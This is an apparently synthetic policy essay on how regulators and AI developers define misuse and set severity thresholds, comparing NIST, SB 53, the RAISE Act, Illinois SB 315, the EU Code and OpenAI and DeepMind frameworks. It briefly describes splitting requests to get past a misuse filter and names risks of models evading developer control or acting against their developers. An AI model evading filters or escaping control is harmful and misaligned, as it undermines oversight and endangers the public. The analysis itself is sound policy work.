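# How to define harmful AI misuse and set dangerous-capability thresholds: scope, actors and what goes undetected

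## What a misuse definition contains and what it controls

AI misuse means people using an AI system to cause harm. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account misuses AI, and so does a criminal group that automates break-ins to computer networks. Legislators, AI companies and standards bodies have written definitions of misuse that differ in scope, including on whether a government can be a misuser and whether unintended harm counts.

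Companies build monitoring systems to find the conduct their policies forbid, and regulators collect reports of the incidents a statute names, so the wording of a definition affects what they look for. A definition and its duties, monitoring, reporting and enforcement form a regime. The definition's scope is the actors, acts and harms it includes, and nobody working inside the regime has a duty to look beyond that scope.

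### The parts of a definition

Most definitions of harmful use can be divided into seven parts. Drafters rarely spell out all seven, so whoever applies the definition has to fill in the rest.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a set of draft guidelines for companies that build large general-purpose AI models. The AI Safety Institute at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, released it in January 2025 as NIST AI 800-1. The glossary's short definition of misuse risk is "a risk that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". Here is that definition marked up part by part.

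| Part | What it settles | Words in the glossary entry | What NIST adds elsewhere in the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | Whose conduct counts | None | "Malicious actors", whom each developer identifies for itself |
| Conduct | What they must do with the system | "misused" | Examples such as weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual images of real people without their consent |
| Intent | Whether they must mean the harm | "deliberately" | Accidental harm is out of scope |
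| Harm | Which kinds of damage count | "harm" | Harm to security, economic security, public health or safety |
| Severity floor | The least harm that counts | None | No minimum; risk combines the probability of a harm with its magnitude |
| Causal contribution | How much the system must add | "to cause" | Only the additional or novel risk that the model introduces |
| Exemption | What drops out although it otherwise fits | None | The executive order behind the draft excepts AI that forms part of a national security system |

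On its own, the glossary entry specifies little except intent. "Misused" repeats the term being defined and implies that there is a proper use, but the entry doesn't specify who decides what that is. It also has no minimum severity, which some statutes set as a number of deaths or a sum of money.

Causal contribution is the least intuitive part. NIST asks developers to assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other digital tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of fraud would succeed 1,000 times a year with existing tools and 1,400 times a year after a new model is released. The marginal harm is 400 frauds a year. The other 1,000 do not count against the model, even if the people committing them all switch to it.

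NIST also gives developers a fuller form to complete, called a threat profile. It has four entries: the malicious task, the actor or actors who might attempt it, how they could use the model for it, and how harm would follow. This is more useful than the glossary entry because the developer has to name an actor. In a footnote, NIST points out that a criminal organisation and a nation state might use the same ability to find software vulnerabilities in different ways, and that each then needs its own profile. But the developer chooses which actors to name, so two companies could both follow the draft conscientiously and prepare for different ones.

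### The scope statement and its status

Besides the glossary, the draft has a scope section that sets out which models, risks and companies the guidelines cover. The guidelines apply to "dual-use foundation models", which are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and can perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to public safety. NIST leaves out accidental harm and smaller, specialised models, though it acknowledges that people can misuse many of these models in harmful ways.

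It is hard to decide which models the definition covers. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments for the Centre for the Governance of AI on NIST's first draft of July 2024, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the training and size criteria. They thought that few if any of these posed serious risks, but that a cautious company might interpret "serious risk" more broadly. They proposed listing inclusions (such as any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) and exclusions (image-only models), and leaving some ambiguity in between because nobody knew exactly which models were dangerous. They also wanted NIST to say that parts of the guidance might suit biological design tools, specialised models that can fall outside the definition despite their potential for harm.

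As far as the public record shows, NIST has never finalised the guidelines. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, according to the notice that accompanied it, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST still listed the second draft as current on 2 March 2026. The draft rests partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft was released. NIST's AI centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST AI 800-1 is therefore a worked example of how to write a scope statement, and no company is legally required to follow it.

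### One case, part by part

Suppose a government agency buys access to a commercial language model and uses it to track critics. Officials feed in social media posts, speeches and press articles, and ask it for a profile of each author that lists their associates. Whether this is misuse depends on nearly every part of the definition.

NIST's draft describes government agencies in the AI supply chain as partners who coordinate national security work and enforce the law against misuse, but its footnote on threat profiles allows for a nation state as a threat actor. People dispute whether governments belong in a misuse definition at all, and both sides can find support in the draft.

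NIST distinguishes unauthorised access, which is a break-in, from unauthorised use, in which someone with legitimate access uses it for an unauthorised purpose, for example by violating the terms of service. If a government agency has paid for access and the vendor's terms forbid the surveillance of critics, officials who use the system for that are engaged in unauthorised use. The same queries about the same people are authorised if the vendor has signed a contract that permits them.

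Intent is also hard to judge here. The definition requires deliberate misuse "to cause harm", and the officials act deliberately but would probably describe their purpose as public order.

The biggest obstacle is the type of harm. Loss of privacy, fear of speaking and arrest on a pretext harm civil liberties, which are not on NIST's list of security, economic security, public health and safety. A reader could interpret "security" to include the critics' personal security, but the agency could also cite security to defend its own actions.

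The model's causal contribution is a reason to count the case as misuse. The agency could have paid analysts to read the same posts, but NIST tells developers to consider whether a model increases the scale or frequency of an activity or lowers its cost, as this one does. The case could still be exempt, regardless of these questions, if the agency's software qualifies as a national security system. Overall, the draft most likely excludes the case, more because of its list of harms than because of its wording about governments.

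### Capability, use and outcome

Drafters also choose whether a rule applies to a capability (what a system can do), a use (what someone does with it) or an outcome (the harm that results). For a biological weapon, the capability is the model's ability to guide a novice through production, the use is a particular person asking for that guidance, and the outcome is an attack. This choice largely determines when anyone can check whether the rule applies.

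Developers can check a capability before release. NIST recommends tests during training, after training and again once the model is part of a product. Testers should adjust prompts, add software tools and retrain the model where necessary to see its best performance. They can start with cheap automated tests that may show a dangerous ability to be absent, and move to expensive ones if the results are unclear. The results still support only an inference about harm. NIST concedes that they may not carry over to real conditions, and that an attack usually requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with. Capability can also grow after release as users learn to augment the model. This is one reason NIST suggests a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model may actually pose.

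A company can forbid a use in advance but can observe it only once somebody has access to the model. For monitoring, NIST suggests automated scanning followed by human review of what the scan picks up. Access can begin inside the company, and NIST also suggests that developers of high-risk models log their own employees' interactions. If a developer has published the model's weights (the files needed to run it), it has no logs to scan and depends on other people's reports.

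A definition that requires a harmful outcome counts a case as misuse only at the last stage, after someone has suffered the harm, someone has noticed it, and an investigator has traced the AI system's part in it. But nobody then has to argue about whether the danger was real.

Existing law restricts uses of AI far more often than capabilities. In the working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) coded the AI provisions of nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Prohibitions addressed what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Outside the EU, they found no jurisdiction that places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. "Waits on harm" is a little strong, since enforcement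 can begin before any harm if someone is monitoring for the banned use, though not before the use itself.

Schuett and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds, stated as a probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, stated as model abilities together with adequate safeguards. A risk threshold is in effect a limit on outcomes that a developer applies in advance by estimating them. Schuett and colleagues advised NIST against letting a comparison of estimated risk with such a threshold alone determine whether a model is released. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering incident-response guidance that may include a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Responders using it would start from an incident, without first having to establish that anyone intended the harm.

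A capability rule is close to useless against the agency that tracks its critics, because the agency uses AI to read posts, summarise them and sort names, which market research firms pay for every day. No test before release could distinguish the dangerous use from the ordinary one, so a drafter who wants to cover this case has to write a rule about use or outcome.

### If-then commitments

Capability rules appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies on severe risks that leading AI developers publish. In these frameworks, developers promise that if tests show a model has reached a described level of ability, called a capability threshold, they will have particular safeguards in place before going further, and will stop if the safeguards are not ready. The main safeguards are security to keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights and restrictions on what users can get the released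 model to do.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares such policies and quotes OpenAI's framework, which has two levels. METR is a research organisation that helped originate the idea of these policies. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI then needs safeguards before it deploys the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

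That threshold includes most parts of a misuse definition. The actor is a novice, the conduct is the creation of a known weapon, and the comparison with 2021 defines the causal contribution. Intent is missing because the model's ability triggers the threshold, even if nobody has done anything wrong yet. The actor can also be a government, as in one Anthropic threshold quoted by METR, which concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

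METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic has since replaced the version METR counted. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

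An if-then commitment lets a company act early, but only on dangers named in the "if". The policies in METR's comparison mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and individual policies add manipulation, discrimination and a few other threats. None of the twelve policies has an entry for surveillance, though Naver and xAI use broad headings ("misuse", "malicious use") that could arguably include it.

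### Missed cases and excluded cases

A regime can fail to catch a harmful use in two ways. In a missed case, reviewers look for that kind of conduct but do not find it, for example because a user rewords a request for malware and the automated filter lets it through. In an excluded case, nobody looks for the conduct because the definition of misuse leaves it out.

A detection rate can hide harmful uses that fall outside a company's definition of misuse. For example, a model might be used harmfully 1,000 times in a year, with 200 of those uses fitting the definition. If the company's monitoring team catches 180 of the 200, it can truthfully report that it catches 90 percent of misuse, although it catches only 18 percent of harmful uses. Improving the filter could raise that share to at most 20 percent, by catching all 200.

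Companies can find misuse that their detection misses by testing themselves. NIST recommends periodic checks of misuse detection, including attempts by testers to get past it. These tests don't find cases that the definition excludes, because the testers take their targets from the same definition. To find those cases, someone has to read the text and look for what is absent. Schwab and colleagues did this across their twenty jurisdictions and recorded confirmed absences as data. The gaps they report include near misses that nobody has a duty to disclose, and groups of related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold and that no mechanism adds together.

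Leaving a risk out of a misuse definition is often reasonable. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties nonprofit, noted that NIST's second draft gives developers no help with biased models, unlawful discrimination or accidental harm (CDT, 2025). It accepted that a single document could not practically cover every risk and thanked the institute for stating the limits openly. But it worried that developers might stop managing the excluded risks, and it pointed them to other NIST guidance. The right test for an exclusion seems to be whether someone else is checking for that risk under another rule.

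Two AI vendors could fail to detect a government agency tracking its critics for different reasons. The first prohibits surveillance of political opponents, but officials get past its filter by splitting their requests into harmless-looking pieces. This is a missed case under the vendor's own definition, and a better filter might catch the next one. The second vendor defines misuse as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, so its filter can work perfectly and still pass every request as ordinary text analysis. The agency's requests would have no effect on that vendor's annual misuse figures.

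## Choosing the harms and how severe they must be

A vendor that defines misuse as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud has chosen which kinds of harm count, but not how severe they must be. Legislators and AI developers often settle both in one sentence that lists harms and sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Lowering that minimum brings in smaller disasters of the listed kinds, but doesn't add any kind of harm missing from the list.

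### One definition in three states

Three American states have adopted nearly the same definition, which comes from the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's creation, storage, use or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

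- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means obtaining property by deceiving its owner)
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Serious injuries count as well as deaths, which summaries tend to omit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, for instance, gives the floor for human harm as more than fifty deaths. An explosion that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would meet the statutory floor but not the one Brookings gives. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of equipment and cut the owner's market value by $5 billion,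 only the $300 million would count towards the floor.

The list of conduct mostly describes a model acting by itself, which is odd if one reads it as a definition of misuse. Only the weapons item clearly covers a person who uses a model as a tool. The words about human oversight apply to cyberattacks as well as to the four crimes. An attack that did $3 billion of damage to a power grid would therefore fall inside the definition if a model carried it out alone, but would seem to fall outside it if a criminal directed the model step by step.

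The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally used different wording. It concerned "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. Besides weapons, the act covered anything a model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments on 27 March 2026.

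The amending bill was S8828, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Its definition matches California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026), so the minimum number of people harmed fell from 100 to just over 50. The definition became more specific mainly because its list of conduct now names a cyberattack and four crimes instead of covering a large part of the penal code.

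Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its engrossed text has the same floor, single-incident rule and list of conduct. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported.

Only California's law is already in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. So does Illinois's, though its duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm describes the three statutes together as "a de facto national compliance standard", since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Developers can do one analysis for all three, but a harm missing from California's list is also missing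 from the other two.

### The EU's definition

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without giving a number. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which advises developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on complying with the Act, reproduces the definition from Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach or its negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

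Companies that sign the Code always have to assess four specified risks:

- **CBRN.** The model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control.** Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

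The cyber item includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, so it covers the criminal who directs the attack on the power grid. The three state laws have no counterpart to harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also look for risks beyond these four, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its account of the Code. The European Commission text gives them examples, including risks to privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, democratic processes and non-human welfare, and risks from the concentration of power. It sets no minimum level of harm and relies instead on words such as "significant" and "large-scale". Its incident-reporting rules apply to much lower levels of harm, covering serious harm to one person's physical or mental health and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

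### Which developers have to look

A severity floor applies only to the developers the law covers. All three states define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois thresholds "materially identical" to those of the other two states.

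California's law requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, and only they can face civil penalties. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The original 2025 text of the RAISE Act classified developers by their spending on computing power rather than their revenue. A start-up that earned $50 million a year and had spent $300 million training one model above the compute threshold would have been a "large developer" under that text, but under the amended text it is an ordinary frontier developer with far fewer duties. The 2025 text also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, if the computing cost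 more than $5 million. The amended text has no such rule, so a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can fall outside the law, however capable it is.

The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of models that Article 51 of the AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk, a scope it already had in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one and applies regardless of the provider's revenue.

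| Text | People | Money | Single incident required | Developers covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | Over 10^26 operations; main duties also need revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, original 2025 text | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | No | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, or a distilled model; developer's total spending over $100 million |
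| New York RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | Yes | As California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No number | No number | No | Presumption above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |

The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. It required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which models and companies the law covers. The yearly review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which sets how severe a harm must be. In New York and Illinois, the responsible offices can recommend changes to any part of the law.

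### Two hundred frauds

Suppose criminals use one frontier model to commit 200 frauds in a year and take $10 million each time. The victims lose $2 billion, twice California's $1 billion floor. But each fraud is a separate incident at 1 percent of the floor, so the frauds don't count as a catastrophe, either individually or together.

An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the 200 frauds. It counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. If one gang had committed all the frauds under a common plan, a regulator could have called them a scheme and added up the losses. Frauds by 200 unconnected gangs would still not have qualified. The draft set the threshold for people harmed at more than 100, a figure that also appears in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and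 Consumer Protection Committee. The final text therefore made it easier for a single disaster to qualify, but harder for a series of connected crimes to do so.

New York's original wording required only that a developer's release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled the damage. A regulator could arguably have added up all 200 frauds, regardless of who committed them, as long as the model had acted without meaningful human intervention.

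SB 53 does not define "incident", so if a model acting on its own committed 200 frauds over one weekend, a lawyer might argue that they were a single incident. But legislators had removed the wording that would have settled the question in the lawyer's favour. If people were directing the model, as fraudsters usually would, the oversight condition would exclude the frauds even if they counted as one incident.

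The single-incident rule makes sense because any general-purpose product with enough users will eventually pass a cumulative total. One million frauds of $1,000 each also come to $1 billion, and a model with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly play some part in that many. Every large developer would then be permanently above the floor, which would mostly measure how many users a model has.

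A drafter could count the 200 frauds without going that far. The rule could add up incidents only if they share a perpetrator or a method, which is roughly what "scheme, or course of conduct" would have done. Or it could set an annual total and count only losses beyond what fraudsters would have taken with older tools, following NIST's idea of marginal risk. The second option is fairer to developers but needs an estimate that nobody can make precisely. Schwab and colleagues found that no mechanism adds together incidents that each fall below the threshold, so without a rule like one of these, the fraud losses would not be added together either.

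### Why repression scores zero

Suppose the government agency that tracks its critics uses a model to profile 20,000 people. Police detain 600 of them for several weeks, and another 5,000 stop publishing because they are afraid. These numbers are also invented. Nobody has died or suffered a serious physical injury, and no property has been damaged. The detainees may have lost wages and paid lawyers, but even at $20,000 each the total is $12 million, and lost wages probably don't count as property damage.

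The frauds caused a kind of harm that the law counts, and the dispute was about adding it up. This case involves almost no harm of that kind. Nobody was killed or injured, so reducing California's floor from 50 people to one would still not cover it.

If guards beat the detainees, some injuries would count towards the floor. The case would still not qualify, because the model read posts and wrote profiles, and the conduct list covers weapons, unsupervised crimes and escape from control. If the agency were a federal agency acting lawfully, a separate exclusion would also apply. To cover this case, a drafter would have to change both the unit of harm and the list of conduct.

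Deaths and dollars are natural units for a legislature because courts already count them and they allow comparison between very different disasters. Some harms of repression can also be counted, such as days in detention or the number of people under surveillance. Fear of speaking is harder to count because it results in things people don't do, such as articles they never write.

Political surveillance can fall under the EU's definition, which covers fundamental rights, and the Code's examples, which include privacy and freedom of expression. The European Commission text also lists high-volume data processing as a possible source of systemic risk. But the risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and an agency can summarise social media posts with a fairly ordinary model. A signatory could reasonably conclude that political surveillance is not a systemic risk of its newest model,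 or that it is, because a better model makes it possible to follow a whole population in detail.

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets a much higher floor for harm than the statutes do, although OpenAI has also published a separate policy written to comply with them. Harm counts as "severe" under the framework if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, these thresholds are respectively 40 and 200 times California's.

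OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. It makes a capability a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and tests before release, if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
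- **Severe.** A plausible threat model reaches the floor.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

Three categories qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion, a category in the previous version, because persuasion risks do not fit its definition of severe harm and its criteria, and because many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also pointed to its other measures, including a ban on using its products to manipulate political views, investigations of influence operations, and support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

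OpenAI did not assess persuasion against each criterion. Researchers can measure persuasion by showing people arguments written by a model and recording whether they change their minds, so measurability is probably not the main obstacle. Severity is a more likely one, because a manipulated election need not kill anyone or destroy property. The last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is also difficult to meet, since propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. But if a government won power through manipulation and then abolished elections, the harm might well count as irremediable.

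A critic could therefore reply that the choice of criteria determined the result. OpenAI measured persuasion by deaths and economic damage, which barely reflect the worst political outcomes, and then removed it for scoring too low. The change also matters in practice because a capability threshold, unlike a usage policy, can delay a release.

The EU Code took the opposite position three months later, putting harmful manipulation on the same list as biological weapons. OpenAI has had to respond to that list in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document adopts the Code's four risk categories, including harmful manipulation, which it describes as covering influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

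The document sets out three capability tiers each for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, although OpenAI calls some of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The section on harmful manipulation is one paragraph long and has no tiers. OpenAI writes that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. The lack of manipulation tiers is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement that signatories define measurable risk tiers, although a fuller unpublished version of the document might contain them.

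OpenAI's argument for monitoring is fairly strong for influence operations, because their success depends on fake accounts, money and an audience, and testing the model alone reveals little about those. The argument is weaker for the manipulation of a single high-stakes decision-maker, which the Code also covers. One long conversation with a minister would not look like a coordinated campaign to anyone monitoring the service.

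OpenAI says its two documents differ because they serve different purposes. The Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, which may go beyond the law and may use different definitions, while the governance framework is meant to meet legal requirements. Even so, the governance framework's wording differs slightly from the statute's. Its definition of systemic risk mentions "greater than 50 fatalities" but omits the serious injuries that SB 53 also counts. This probably makes little difference, because the figure is only one example within a broader phrase about "severe harm", but a reader who knew only OpenAI's version would misjudge the law's minimum number of casualties.

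The same term can also mean different things in different documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than a statutory one, so the phrase in an Anthropic policy does not imply California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

### The case for a high floor

The best argument for a high severity threshold is that it keeps a separate process focused on rare disasters. A safety team has limited time, and without that process it could easily neglect a severe, unprecedented risk while handling thousands of ordinary complaints a day. But OpenAI's argument holds only if lesser harms get real attention elsewhere in the company, and the existence of another policy doesn't show that they do.

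A second argument is legal certainty, because a company needs to know whether a duty applies before it trains or releases a model, and a regulator must be able to prove a breach. The California Legislature wanted coverage tests that were simple, usable before training, and verifiable by outsiders. Governor Hochul objected to the first RAISE Act on similar grounds. But the amended Act is more specific even though it sets a lower minimum for the number of people harmed, which suggests that certainty depends more on clear wording than on a high number.

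The weakest of the three arguments supporters can make for a high floor seems to be that it keeps attention on things people can measure. SB 53 applies its "more than 50 people" threshold to a foreseeable risk, so a developer has to forecast a disaster that may never have happened before. No test can distinguish a model that might contribute to 49 deaths from one that might contribute to 51. Losses from fraud are far below the floor but much easier to measure, because they occur all the time.

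Requiring risks to be measurable can also exclude very severe ones. In the same revision that dropped persuasion, OpenAI made nuclear and radiological capabilities a "Research Category", which it studies without setting capability thresholds. It expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. It explained that no one can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that materials such as fissile fuel are hard to obtain. Both points are reasonable, but they left OpenAI tracking nuclear capabilities less formally than cybersecurity, even though nuclear capabilities could kill more people than most cyberattacks.

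### The case for a lower or wider one

The argument for a lower severity threshold is that smaller harms are already happening and provide earlier evidence of whether safeguards work. A regime that considers only disasters may run for years without a qualifying event, so its operators learn little about their safeguards. SB 53 partly reflects this reasoning, since one death is enough for a critical safety incident if it results from loss of control of a model or from theft of its weights. There is no similar provision for fraud, however many cases occur.

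Widening the list is more contentious, because people have to agree on what counts as harm. Participants in the drafting of the EU Code, for example, disagreed over whether developers should have to assess risks to fundamental rights in the same way as weapons and cyberattacks.

Those who wanted fundamental rights on the compulsory list could cite the Act itself. Article 3(65) puts these rights alongside public health and safety, without ranking them lower. If the Code made them optional, a voluntary document would in effect narrow a statute. Developers also tend to build tests for the risks they must assess, so an optional risk may never get a test, and the lack of a test then becomes a reason to keep the risk optional.

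The opposing case also rests on the text, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination and invasion of privacy are common with much weaker systems, and other EU laws already address them. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen, but it knows much less about how an employer or a police force will use the model. Judging whether their conduct infringes a right also usually means balancing that right against others. A company might respond to such a duty by writing a long document and changing nothing about the model.

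The final text of the European Commission Code compromises on fundamental rights. Risks to these rights are one of five types that signatories must consider when they search for further systemic risks, and the Code recognises capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement" of them as a source of risk. But the four specified risks cover fundamental rights only where harmful manipulation undermines them. A signatory must therefore consider political surveillance, but may decide that there is nothing to assess.

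A drafter who wanted a firmer rule could set a separate minimum severity threshold for rights violations. The Code mentions characteristics that would help, including how many people a risk affects and how hard it is to reverse. A statute might, for example, cover the unlawful detention of more than 100 people, or the secret profiling of more than 10,000 because of their political views. These numbers are invented, but no more arbitrary than a threshold of 50 deaths. The word "unlawful" would be a bigger problem than the numbers, because in the countries where repression is worst, the government responsible may control the courts that would have to apply it.

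## Deciding whether governments and large firms count as misusers

If a misuse definition covers only unlawful repression, a government that controls its courts can decide that it has done nothing wrong. Google DeepMind's definition has a similar weakness, but it lets the AI developer decide what counts as misuse.

### Misuse as use against the developer's wishes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm "against the developer's wishes". It groups other risks into three areas. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.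 In a mistake, the system doesn't know that its output will cause harm. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and nobody intends the harm.

The definition doesn't exclude governments as such. Shah and colleagues' examples of misuse include reports of state-affiliated groups using generative AI in cyber operations. Whether a use counts as misuse depends on whether the developer permitted it, much as in NIST's category of unauthorised use.

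Shah and colleagues define their four risk areas in a way that excludes abuse by the developer itself. Suppose the leaders of an AI company use its model to break into a competitor's network. This isn't misuse, because they aren't acting against the developer's wishes. It isn't misalignment, because the model does what they ask. Nor is it a mistake or a structural risk, because both the model and the leaders know what they are doing. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas are not exhaustive, so this gap doesn't contradict their scheme.

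It is also unclear who "the developer" is. A junior engineer who breaks the company's written policy is clearly a misuser. A chief executive who gives an order that breaks it is a harder case, because he could be said to have acted against the developer's wishes as set out in the policy, yet he may be able to change that policy the next morning.

Shah and colleagues list unprecedented surveillance and the entrenchment of dictatorships as structural risks, which they leave outside the paper's scope. This is an odd category for surveillance, since governments usually conduct it deliberately. In discussing misuse, they also describe how AI could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it, because a bad actor would need less help from other people. Under their definition, though, this counts as misuse only if the developer would have wanted to stop the person in control.

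Shah and colleagues define misuse this way for a practical reason. They group risks by what would prevent them, and their measures against misuse are training the model to refuse, monitoring users, restricting access to vetted groups and protecting the model's weights. A developer applies all of these measures to others, and none will reliably stop a person with the authority to switch them off. A government agency would also probably pass the vetting. The definition therefore works well as a plan for a safety team, but much less well as a general account of who can misuse AI.

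Shah and colleagues describe their definition as similar to that of "malicious use" in a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. The 2018 definition covers any individual or organisation that deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine the security of another individual, organisation or collective. Both definitions cover criminals, but the 2018 one doesn't mention the developer's wishes, so it also covers a developer that attacks its competitors and an agency that intimidates people with properly licensed software.

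### Empowered attackers and power concentration

People use "AI misuse" for two threats that call for different remedies. One is that weak actors gain the ability to do enormous damage. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried seriously to produce biological weapons and failed, and a similar group with a good enough model might succeed. Defenders will have AI too, so the danger is greatest where a new ability helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

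The other threat is that people who are already powerful gain far more power over everyone else. A president might use AI to seize powers that the constitution denies him, and then to carry out more surveillance than any secret police could staff today. The chief executive of an AI company might try to take over a country.

Developers can limit attacks by ordinary users if they train models to refuse harmful requests and filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. These measures do much less to prevent power concentration. An executive may be able to obtain a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and a government may be able to take over the system by law or by force. Better computer security helps against thieves, and controls on insiders help against rogue employees, but neither stops people who are authorised to do what they are doing. Transparency probably helps more, because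 a small group will find it harder to seize power if many people know what a developer's systems can do and who is using them.

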